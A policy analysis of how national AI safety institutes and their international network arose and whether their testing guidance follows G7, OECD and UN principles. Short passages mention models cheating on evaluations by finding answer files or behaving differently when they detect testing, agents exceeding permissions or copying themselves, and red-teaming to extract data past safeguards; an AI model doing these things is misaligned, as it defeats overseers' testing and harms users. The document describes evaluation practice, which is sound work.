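In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. G7 leaders agreed to begin the Hiroshima AI Process the following month. The British government told Parliament that it had renamed the taskforce on 7 September. Sunak announced on 26 October that there would be an AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), to a House of Lords committee. The G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima texts four days later.

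The Hiroshima texts therefore can't explain the taskforce. They could have influenced the decision to make it permanent, because G7 officials had been working on them since May. But the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), does not mention them or cite any text from the G20, the OECD or the United Nations, though it mentions the Bletchley summit repeatedly.

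The reasons ministers gave for founding safety institutions would have been just as true without the G7. They called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", meaning it had taken governments by surprise. They wrote that AI companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves and that nobody outside could verify the results. They also argued that only governments could test for some national security threats, because the testers need secret information.

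The institute's three tasks were to test advanced AI, do safety research and share information. Its first tests were to cover misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards and loss of control. That list overlaps with the risks in the G7's Code, but the taskforce had already hired safety researchers, who became the core of the institute.

No act of Parliament created the UK institute. Ministers promised to maintain funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, if the institute still needed it. CSIS put this at about £50 million a year, when most of the other members had roughly $10 million.

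The United States announced its own institute at the same summit, less than a week after Sunak's announcement, so it can't have been copying a working British institute. The more direct cause was domestic. The White House created the institute within NIST following President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Congress had not put the institute into law, and a year later Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies asking it to do so, which suggests that another president could easily have closed or changed the institute.

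### What the summits asked for

The texts from the Bletchley summit come closer to a request for safety institutions than anything from the G7, G20, OECD or United Nations, but they don't quite amount to one.

The EU and 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya, agreed the main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Their agenda for the risks of advanced AI included tools for safety testing and "developing relevant public sector capability". A government could develop that capability by hiring five experts for an existing ministry, without founding a new institution. The signatories also noted that common principles and codes of conduct could be useful, probably with the G7's work in mind.

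A smaller meeting on 2 November went further. It brought together Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, along with ten AI companies. According to the UK government's chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public bodies' ability to test advanced models. Britain presented its new institute as its contribution and promised to help partner countries develop the same ability.

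The same eleven met again, mostly by video, at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), their leaders supported their "existing and ongoing efforts" to "create or expand AI safety institutes". This was the first major text to mention such institutes by name, but Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had already set theirs up. It could have encouraged the remaining signatories to found institutes, but it cannot explain why the first four did.

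The Seoul leaders discussed the multilateral texts and the institutes in separate paragraphs. In one, they promised to keep supporting the use of the Hiroshima Code. In another, they acknowledged the Friends Group and welcomed the revised OECD principles and the UN resolution on safe AI. They never described the institutes as a way of carrying out any of these. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), traced the leaders' work on safety science to Bletchley and the statement on testing, and did not mention the G7.

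### Japan, the likeliest case

Japan's government is the most likely to have founded a safety institution because of the principles. It chaired the G7 during the Hiroshima talks and opened an institute less than three months after ministers finished the Comprehensive Policy Framework.

Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party treated the principles and the institute as separate projects. On 14 December 2023, its digital policy group called for guidelines for Japanese businesses based on the Hiroshima texts in an urgent proposal on AI safety, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*. The group then called for a safety institute that would work with those in Britain and the United States. It praised the government's leadership of the Hiroshima process but added that the world was already looking beyond rule-making, citing examples such as the Bletchley summit and the two new institutes.

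A week later Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council that Japan would have an institute too. The council also discussed the Hiroshima process that day, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategy Council* (2023). Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* (2023) described the institute as complementing Japan's work in the G7, and the Government of Japan mentioned the planned institute near the end of an article about the Hiroshima process. Officials evidently saw the institute and the Hiroshima process as connected.

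When the institute opened on 14 February 2024, however, the economy ministry gave "growing international interests about the AI safety" as the reason. The ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) names the British and American institutes as partners and does not mention Hiroshima. The Cabinet Office's plan for the institute's first months, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), does not mention Hiroshima either. It states that Japan had set up an institute, as the United States and Britain had done, and attaches a page on each.

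The best evidence for the Hiroshima process's influence comes from the institute itself. Its director, Akiko Murakami, told officials from across government on 29 February that Japan had led a movement for AI safety that began with the Hiroshima process, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). In an August 2025 presentation, J-AISI (2025), as the institute now calls itself, dated its founding "Following the Hiroshima AI Process and the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit". "Following" could mean "because of" or only "after". Both statements also come from people who benefit from a link to Japan's best-known achievement in AI diplomacy.

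Japanese Cabinet officials later gave Britain most of the credit. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a briefing from early 2026, says that the Bletchley summit set off the discussions that led Britain and the United States to found institutes, and that Japan acted on Kishida's instruction the next month. Its timeline lists the founding of Japan's institute in the row for the summits and the institutes, which is separate from the row for the G7 and the OECD.

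The institute's first tasks included comparing Japan's AI guidelines for business with the American framework for managing AI risk, and considering how to base evaluations on the guidelines. Those guidelines incorporate the G7's Hiroshima principles, so part of the institute's work came indirectly from the G7. But the institute was also to translate the American framework into Japanese, so the G7 was not its only model.

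Japan again took Britain as its model when it decided to expand the institute. The Cabinet Office admitted that the body had 31 staff, including people with other jobs, and could not do its own technical evaluations. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to aim for 200 staff, "like the UK". If the government had seen the institute mainly as a tool for the Hiroshima Code, it would more likely have based its plans on what the Code required.

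The Hiroshima Process probably contributed to Japan's decision to found an institute. It had let the prime minister claim leadership on AI safety, and the officials working on it would have found it awkward to lack a technical body when their partners had one. But that lack was noticeable because of the partners' institutes, and those institutes or the Bletchley summit appear in every Japanese account of the decision.

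### The European Union's office comes from its own law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima process began. The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024, when the Act was close to adoption. The Act took effect on 1 August that year, and its obligations apply in stages.

The Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Office exists mainly to supervise those developers, work out what the duties mean in practice and investigate breaches. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 56 also required the Office to see that a code of practice was ready by 2 May 2025. A voluntary text like the G7's creates no comparable need for an office, since nobody has to enforce it.

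International principles did affect the law that the Office applies. *AI for Good*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, points out that the Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's. Article 56 also requires the Office to take international approaches into account when it works on codes of practice. The OECD's wording could therefore help decide whether a company's product counts as AI, and the European code could resemble the G7's.

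The Hiroshima talks may also have shaped the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which EU lawmakers were still negotiating in October 2023. If so, the talks influenced the rules the Office enforces, but the EU would have needed an enforcer even without that influence.

The European case also shows the limits of the rival explanations. The EU didn't need Bletchley or Britain's example to create its AI Office, though they may have influenced the smaller decision to give the Office a separate safety unit. The Atlantic Council lists that unit among the steps governments took after Bletchley.

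### How the Network began

In Seoul, the eleven leaders stated an "ambition to develop an international network among key partners". CSIS credits Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, with launching the network there. In September 2024, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced its initial members, who met in San Francisco that November.

Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, were not on the list. Kenya was on it despite not having signed the statement. It had, however, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and was one of the wider group behind the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

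The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set itself four areas of work in its mission statement of 21 November: research, testing, guidance and helping countries in all regions take part. The members wrote that they were building on the Seoul Statement, and they cited no text from the G7, the OECD or the United Nations.

A second document from the same meeting, on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, did. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that the members' approach built on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments and on progress made through the OECD and the Hiroshima process. This suggests that the multilateral texts mattered when the members wrote technical guidance, but not when they explained why the Network existed.

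The United States was the Network's first chair. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The Network still had the same ten members in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and in July, when the AI Security Institute reported on its meeting in Seoul.

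The Network admits other government offices as well as safety institutes, so membership doesn't prove that a country has an institute. According to CSIS, when Kenya and Australia joined, they had not said whether they would set one up.

### Did governments copy Britain?

British ministers thought so. Sunak said in May 2024 that "numerous countries followed suit", and Donelan said that others had answered Britain's "call to arms", according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Both had an obvious interest in saying this. TIME gave a similar account.

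The evidence from countries that copied others is more convincing, and Japan's is the clearest. In South Korea, 유, 노 and colleagues at the state-funded Software Policy & Research Institute described the Bletchley summit as the event that drew other countries into work on AI safety. They listed the British, American and Japanese institutes, then discussed their own government's decision.

That decision became official at the Seoul summit, which South Korea co-hosted with Britain. Britain had launched its institute at its own summit, and France named its own shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. India announced one around the same time and hosted the next summit a year later. A government about to host dozens of ministers to discuss AI has good reason to want something to show them by then, and none of the G7, G20, OECD or UN texts created a similar deadline.

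It is harder to show that Britain helped other countries found their institutes than that it set an example for them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri claim that it helped, but they link to a British government press release from May 2024 that mentions existing institutes only in the United States, Japan and Singapore and does not describe any help in founding them.

Singapore and the United States agreed to be partners of the British institute when it opened, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. CSIS lists British partnerships with Canada and France, and several national institutes use Inspect, the free testing software that Britain's institute wrote. Using it would save a new institute months of work. But these arrangements mostly help institutes to function, and don't show that Britain persuaded any government to open one.

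### Endorsers compared with founders

The table compares the Friends Group with four other sets of countries, counting the EU as one member and using membership of the Network as a rough sign of having an institution.

| Group | Members | In the Network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Friends Group, August 2026 | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| G20 members that accepted the OECD's principles in 2019 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
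| G7 and the EU | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

All ten members of the Network belong to the Friends Group, and none of the roughly 124 UN member states outside the group is in the Network. But the group began only in May 2024, after Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU had founded their safety bodies and Canada had promised money for one. Excluding those six, four of the remaining 64 Friends Group members (6%) later joined the Network.

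Those four are Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. France belongs to the G7 and helped write the principles, so it almost certainly knew them before it joined the Friends Group. South Korea announced its institute the month the group began, at a summit it had been preparing for some time.

The other 60 members matter just as much, because they endorsed the spirit of the Hiroshima process but none has an institution in the Network.

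Selection accounts for much of the 82% for the Seoul Statement, so the figure supports the summit explanation less strongly than it appears to. Britain invited a small group of close partners with a serious interest in AI to the meeting on testing, and the same group signed at Seoul. Several had already opened safety institutes by then, which made it easy for them to sign a statement praising such institutes.

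The Bletchley Declaration is a fairer comparison because its signatories were more varied and nearly all of them signed before founding a safety institution. About a third are now in the Network, a higher share than in the Friends Group, but the Bletchley signatories were also richer on average and more involved in AI.

### Germany, Italy and the rest of the G20

Germany and Italy received the same G7 texts as Britain and Japan, and their leaders also signed the Seoul Statement, but neither country has joined the Network under its own name.

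The EU is part of the explanation. The AI Office represents the Union in the Network and supervises the largest models for all member states, so a separate German or Italian institute would repeat some of the Office's work. But France is also in the EU and wanted its own body. It also had a summit to host and a leading AI company, Mistral AI.

Italy's absence is more striking because it hosted the June 2024 Apulia summit, where G7 leaders promised closer coordination between their AI institutes. Three months later, Italy was not on the Network's list. G7 membership evidently did not oblige a government to have an institute, even when the G7 was discussing such institutes.

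The G20's 2019 principles had even less effect. All 19 countries then in the group accepted the principle that AI systems should be safe, and seven of them now have bodies in the Network. Argentina, Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye do not. Most of the seven set up their bodies more than four years after accepting the principles and within two years of ChatGPT's release, so the release is a much more likely trigger.

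Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye agreed to the Bletchley declaration but did not join the Network. A summit text on its own seems to have done about as little as a G7 text to lead governments to found safety institutions. The governments that acted after Bletchley were mainly those in the smaller meeting, with Britain offering partnerships.

China's counterpart outside the Network is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese universities and research institutes presented in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing bodies rather than a single government laboratory, and it gives foreign institutes a contact in China. China has never endorsed the Hiroshima texts, so they can't be the reason for the association. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but the association fits imitation much better than the influence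 of any set of principles, since its organisers could see that other major AI powers had institutes and China did not.

### The case for influence and the case against

The most persuasive argument that the principles led governments to found safety institutions is that officials who spent months discussing external testing were likely to notice that their own governments couldn't do any. From May 2023, officials from seven governments and the European Commission had to agree on what developers should test for and whom they should tell. Within about a year, six of those eight participants had founded a testing body, promised money for one or, in France's case, started a research programme on evaluation.

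The Code also left work that an institute could do. CSIS points out that it gives developers little guidance on how to assess risks, and that diplomats without technical training often write such texts. J-AISI lists Hiroshima first in the account of its own founding, which is consistent with this.

However, Britain had funding and the beginnings of a team before the Hiroshima process began, and the United States acted under a presidential order. Japan referred to both countries when it launched its institute. The EU needed an office to enforce its law. None of the texts included a request for a safety institution, and two G7 countries did not bring one into the Network.

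If the G7 had never begun the Hiroshima process, Britain would still have had its taskforce and summit, the EU would still have had its law, and South Korea would still have had a summit to prepare for. Japan might have waited longer to found its institute. If Britain had held no summit and opened no institute, Japan's ministry would have had one fewer example to cite, the Seoul leaders would have had no earlier meeting to build on, and the Network might well not exist.

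The Hiroshima process probably contributed to Japan's decision to found a safety institute, and it may have made the idea of public testing more familiar to other G7 governments. Britain's example and the summits explain more of the decisions to found such institutions, and national law was decisive in the EU. There is no good evidence that a G20 or UN text led to any of them, and the UN passed its first AI resolution after Britain, the United States and Japan had acted.

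The judgement on Japan is the most likely to change. Cabinet papers from December 2023 would show whether Kishida's advisers proposed the institute as the next step after Hiroshima or as a response to Britain and the United States.

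## Do the institutions' tests and guidance follow the principles?

The institutions take most of their methods from one another and from researchers, and very little directly from the G7, G20, OECD or UN texts. Japan's AI Safety Institute comes closest to following the principles, because it presents its guides as part of the work Japan began with the Hiroshima AI Process. The Network's joint guidance cites no text from any of the four bodies. In 2026 the Network also had some influence on new political texts, because the governments writing them turned to it for methods.

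### Japan's guide to evaluation

J-AISI published its guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024 and issued the latest edition in July 2026. The guide is mainly for managers and executives at companies that develop or supply AI systems, and it covers what to check, when, and who should do it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025, English edition) says in its introduction that Japan "has led the Hiroshima AI Process" and contributed to global rules by compiling the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. It then discusses the difficulties of putting AI safety into practice, such as how hard it is to see why a model behaves as it does. The Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct also come first in the reference list. A reader could reasonably conclude that the institute wrote the guide to help companies carry out the principles.

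The institute drew its list of things to check from other sources. It started with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and picked out six elements: a human-centric approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It then searched American, British and Singaporean publications for related items and arrived at ten areas to evaluate, including harmful output, manipulation and data quality.

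Each area comes with practical checks. For harmful output, a company should give its system test prompts about cyberattacks, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction and see whether the system withholds the dangerous information. For fairness, the company should ask questions whose answers should not depend on personal attributes such as nationality or gender, then see whether the answers change when those attributes do.

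J-AISI's summary of the July 2026 edition has a table showing which foreign publications discuss each of the ten areas. Two of the five publications are from NIST, two are from Singapore and one is the interim scientific report on AI safety that Britain published in 2024. The Hiroshima texts are not in the table.

Some Hiroshima content probably reached the guide indirectly, since the business guidelines incorporate the G7 principles. But the six elements look more like the OECD's 2019 principles than the Code's list of dangers. The OECD principles already covered fairness, privacy, transparency and security. The 2025 edition also dealt mainly with direct effects on users, such as abuse or discrimination in a chatbot's replies, whereas the Code extends to critical infrastructure, democratic values and chain reactions across a city. The institute acknowledged that wider effects on society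 matter, but said experts were still discussing how to evaluate them.

### Agents and a misleading match

The July 2026 revision was about AI agents. J-AISI's staff collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications. They added checks to most of the existing areas and created two new areas, on autonomous behaviour and on how agents interact with outside systems. In both areas, a company should be able to watch continuously for actions that exceed an agent's permissions, and to stop or correct the agent when it finds one. It should also check that an agent does not take on risky tasks outside its role, such as buying goods or signing up for services.

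One of the risks in the J-AISI guide is that agents copy themselves until nobody can control their number. The G7 had listed models that copy themselves in the Code in 2023. The guide also covers the ability to stop an agent, which resembles the OECD's 2024 provision on overriding harmful systems. But neither the OECD's principles nor any G7 text is among the publications J-AISI names for this revision. Those include the 2026 International AI Safety Report, NIST's work on standards for agents and guidance from OWASP, a group that works on software security. J-AISI could have learned of both problems from researchers and software engineers, who were also worried about them.

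### Japan's guide to red-teaming

The G7 recommended red-teaming in the Code but did not explain how to do it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out five steps for planning, five for the attack and five for reporting and repairs.

Suppose a company has a customer chatbot that looks up answers in internal documents. The company would first set a budget, decide whether to hire outside testers and agree whom to alert if something went wrong. The testers would then work out what an attacker might want, such as customer records, and try to get it, first with individual prompts and then by attacking the whole system. Finally, the company would fix the weaknesses and check that the fixes worked. J-AISI revised this guide after red-teaming a similar system, and published examples of the documents such an exercise produces.

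Companies should test their systems before release and again afterwards, as under the Code's first two principles. However, the institute also cites a NIST guide to information security testing, a field where repeated testing is ordinary practice, so the advice may have come from there instead. The reference list includes both Hiroshima texts, along with publications from Anthropic, OpenAI and standards bodies. Its only OECD entry is a database of AI incidents, not the AI principles.

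The Hiroshima process partly influenced J-AISI's guides. It gave the institute a reason to write them and a way to explain them to Japanese companies, but most of the practical instructions came from elsewhere.

### American, British, Singaporean and Canadian guidance

Other members of the Network have written guidance on narrower technical questions. NIST published a draft guide to automated testing in 2026, which specialists call NIST AI 800-2. Britain's institute described in 2025 how testers can bring out what a model is able to do. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, produced a starter kit for testing products that companies build on language models. Canada's institute wrote Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

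The table shows how these documents connect with the Network's guidance of July 2026 and with one another.

| Document | Subject | Connection with other members' work |
|---|---|---|
| American draft | Automated tests of language models | Main basis of the Network's guidance; Canada also cites it |
| British protocol | Bringing out a model's abilities | The Network refers testers to it on dividing up test questions |
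| Singaporean starter kit | Safety and reliability of finished products | The Network refers testers to it on metrics, trial runs and automatic graders |
| Canadian article | What testers should publish | Cites the American draft, an American report template and the Network's guidance |

The Canadian article cites no G7, G20, OECD or UN text. Canada chaired the G7 in 2025, so its government must have known the Code. But the article helps determine which findings are too sensitive to publish, a question the Code left open.

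Canada's institute sorts information by audience. The public should get enough to understand a result. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive details under suitable controls. Developers may need the full account of a weakness to repair it. For example, if a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer and perhaps a safety institution should see the prompt, while the public learns only that the safeguard failed and roughly how the tester checked it.

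The article also explains how to read a score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. Another model that gets 87 right may be no better, because the two ranges overlap. A government that bought the second model only for its higher score could be relying on a chance difference. The Code's provisions on transparency reports contain no guidance this specific on presenting results.

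### Joint tests across languages

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each member's part in the Network's joint testing exercises, lists three that have been published: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and one on agents in July 2025. It found no published exercise after that.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine members that took part in the language tests. The United States is the only current member not listed. The testers wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold across languages and kinds of harm. They also compared an AI grader's judgements with people's.

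Both questions matter because developers may test their safeguards most thoroughly in English. A model could refuse to help with a fraud when asked in English but help when asked in Swahili. If the testers relied on an AI grader that handled Swahili poorly, they might miss the failure.

The participants' main results were a common approach to testing safety in several languages and the conclusion that graders could capture a model's limitations better if they could give one answer several labels. For example, an answer might begin with a refusal but then provide the harmful instructions, so labelling it only "refused" would be misleading. The participants considered the scores useful indications of how well safeguards work, but not the purpose of the exercise.

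UNESCO's Recommendation covers cultural diversity, so the language tests fit at least one of the multilateral texts. A simpler explanation for the tests is that people in Japan, Kenya and South Korea use AI models in their own languages, and their governments need to know whether the safeguards work in those languages.

### Joint tests of agents

The July 2025 exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and all the other members except the United States took part, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia brought in researchers from five organisations, including a university institute and private testing firms.

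Agents are harder to test than chatbots because an agent can reach a correct result through dangerous steps. For example, an agent might book the right hotel but send the guest's passport number to a stranger, and a tester who checked only the booking would miss this. The participants therefore focused on improving how they examine an agent's steps, not on ranking models.

The Code's list of risks also includes cyberattacks and breaches of privacy. But a bank or a police force would have suggested the same subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence that the members chose them because of the Code.

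Some joint work has continued in smaller groups. South Korea and Singapore have since tested agents together for data leaks, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion article on the OECD's website.

### What the members agreed in February 2026

After the exercises, the Network concentrated on written guidance. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in 2025, and in February 2026 Britain's institute published eight points of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

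- decide what a test is for before designing it
- explain the methods so that others can repeat it
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make the tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

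The article does not refer to any G7, G20, OECD or UN principle. Most of its points would also be good advice for testing a medicine or a teaching method. They concern how to test, whereas the Code mainly covers which dangers to test for and when.

The members also listed five questions they had not settled. One was whether testers should use a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. For example, a tester who reports that a model scores well on biology questions would also explain how that knowledge could help someone make a weapon. The Code's approach to testing starts with a list of risks, yet more than two years after the G7 leaders welcomed it, the institutions and the companies they consulted still disagreed about whether every test needs a link to a risk. Their doubt was reasonable, since some tests only compare general abilities, but the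 disagreement suggests that the Code was not their starting point.

The other open questions concerned priorities, disclosure, report templates and how to test whole systems as well as models. By July several members had written about them. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advised testers with little money to start with the decision their results will inform. If no result would change that decision, the test is probably not worth running. Singapore's institute recommended testing a complete product in a realistic setting and judging both what it achieves and how it does so.

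### The best-practice document of July 2026

*Best Practice*, the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluation of language models. It is for independent testers who use existing tests and let software, often another language model, grade the answers. Most of these tests measure capability, or how well a model performs a task.

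The guidance is detailed. For example, testers often need to adjust their prompts and settings to find out what a model can do. If they do this using the same questions they later report results on, the score will be too high, just as a student does better on an exam after practising with the actual paper. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three sets. With 100 questions, a tester might use three to explore how the model behaves, 75 to refine the prompts and the remaining 22 for the final score.

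Testers should also look for cheating. A model may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. It may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested, even if its output doesn't mention this. Testers should keep full records and read some transcripts themselves, because an average score can hide all of these problems.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the Network left out. Testers will not learn from the guidance how to build new tests or interpret results, and it does not cover these types of evaluation:

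| Type left out | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Whether somebody can get round the safeguards |
| Tests of agents | How well a system uses tools and completes long tasks |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Human uplift studies | Whether a model helps people do more than they could with, say, an internet search |
| Expert assessments | Whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level |
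| Open-world evaluations | A newer field, which the guidance mentions only briefly |

The members noted that much of their advice also applies to agents and that they may cover the omitted types later. Starting with the simplest and cheapest tests was sensible, because new testers will probably run these first. But the guidance therefore helps with only part of the testing under the Code's first principle, and it leaves out red-teaming, the only method the G7 recommended by name.

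### What the guidance builds on

The Network's members drew mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American document that was still a public draft at the time, and refer to it ten times before the bibliography. They took from it three considerations that should guide the design of a test: whether the results are comparable, whether they hold in real use, and how much the test costs.

None of the 27 works in the bibliography is a G7, G20, OECD or UN text, and the guidance doesn't mention one elsewhere. Most are research papers or technical publications from the institutions themselves. The only text from an international body is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the members cite for its technical requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. The EU's code may have been more useful to them than the G7's because it sets conditions for a good test, while the Hiroshima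 texts mostly recommend that developers carry out tests.

The White House rejects international control of AI, but an American agency wrote the document that ten members used as the basis for their common methods. Technical guidance can spread this way because using it doesn't require anyone to give up authority.

### Shared purpose more than content

A missing citation is weak evidence by itself that the principles had no influence, because an engineer explaining how many questions to put in a test has no particular reason to mention the G7. It is more useful to ask what the institutions would have written without the principles.

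Without the multilateral principles, the Network's guidance would probably be almost identical, since the members could have taken every technical recommendation in it from the research and guidance they cite. J-AISI's guides would lose part of their introductions and any content that came from the principles through the business guidelines. They would still cover harmful output, privacy, security and the risks of agents, because the American, British and Singaporean publications covered those topics.

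The principles provide a purpose that governments share, which an institution can cite when a company asks why it should cooperate. But the institution still has to work out how to run a reliable test.

Neither the principles nor the Network's guidance covers how test results should affect the decision to release a model. The G7 did not specify what result should stop a release, and the Network excluded the interpretation of results from its guidance. A company could follow both, learn that its model can break into a poorly defended computer network, and still not know whether to release it.

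The article on the OECD's website suggests a closer connection by proposing that evaluation developers draw on safety institutes' work and consider the company reports made under the Hiroshima Reporting Framework.

### The Paris Declaration

Diplomats have begun to rely on the testers. In October 2026 the G7 chair listed the Network as one source of help with frontier models. The text France published on 9 November as the Paris Call gives the Network a clearer role. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, which has three main commitments.

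The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They recognised that the Network can help make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

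Under the second commitment, everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role. Governments recognised that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The Hiroshima Code has no comparable provision on shutting down a model during training.

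The third commitment is to share information and warn one another early about serious incidents. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees and others who want to report dangers without losing their jobs or facing legal action.

The Dutch government's copy lists nine states and nine companies:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
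- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported six states and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's list is probably the better source, since it names every signatory and appeared the day after the signing. According to both sources, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only four of the Network's ten members are on the Dutch list, so most of the institutions that would help develop the methods belong to governments that have not endorsed the plan.

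Critics also objected, fairly, that the Declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk. An outsider could easily check whether the signatories had published their findings in a standard format, but without a deadline nobody can say that they are late. On incidents, the signatories promised only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The Hiroshima texts had no deadlines for developers either, but the G7 at least arranged for companies to report afterwards.

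The plan also depends on the institutions' unfinished work. A standard format needs a report template, and in February the Network's members had not agreed how flexible that template should be. The public repository could include red-teaming protocols, but Canada's institute warns testers not to publish anything that would help an attacker. The institute also recommends withholding many test questions, because developers may train later models on published ones. Canada signed the Declaration, and the word "non-sensitive" allows this caution, but somebody will have to decide what counts as sensitive.

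The larger difficulty is that the Declaration concentrates on misuse and loss of control, while the Network's guidance covers automated tests of capability. Such a test can show that a model knows how to attack a computer network, but not whether a criminal could get past the safeguards or whether the model would attack without being asked. The members plan to work on agents next, which should help with the risks of greater autonomy, but they would still need common methods for testing safeguards.

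## Why did several institutions change name and purpose after 2024?

The institutions changed because of new governments and growing worries about national security. Over ten months in 2025, Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, and the Network removed it from its own. The multilateral principles can't explain these changes because they stayed the same during that time. The G7's Code still had its 2023 wording, the OECD had last revised its principles in May 2024, and the UN resolution on safe AI still stood.

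| Body | New name | What changed in the work | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | A team on criminal misuse, closer ties with defence, no focus on bias or free speech | Tests of advanced models, research on risks from the models themselves |
| American institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Assessments of foreign models, defence of American firms against foreign regulation | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
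| The Network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Britain became coordinator | The same ten members, work on testing methods |

### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI for biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers also hoped a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, so that more people would use it and the economy would grow. They cited no text from the G7, the G20, the OECD or the United Nations. Kyle (2025) repeated the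 security argument ten days after the announcement in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This was mostly true, since the 2023 plans already included tests for misuse and loss of control. But the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Its first tests in 2023 were also meant to cover effects on society, which could easily have included bias, but now it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. After the change, a researcher would have had a harder time justifying a project to check whether a recruitment model treats women unfairly.

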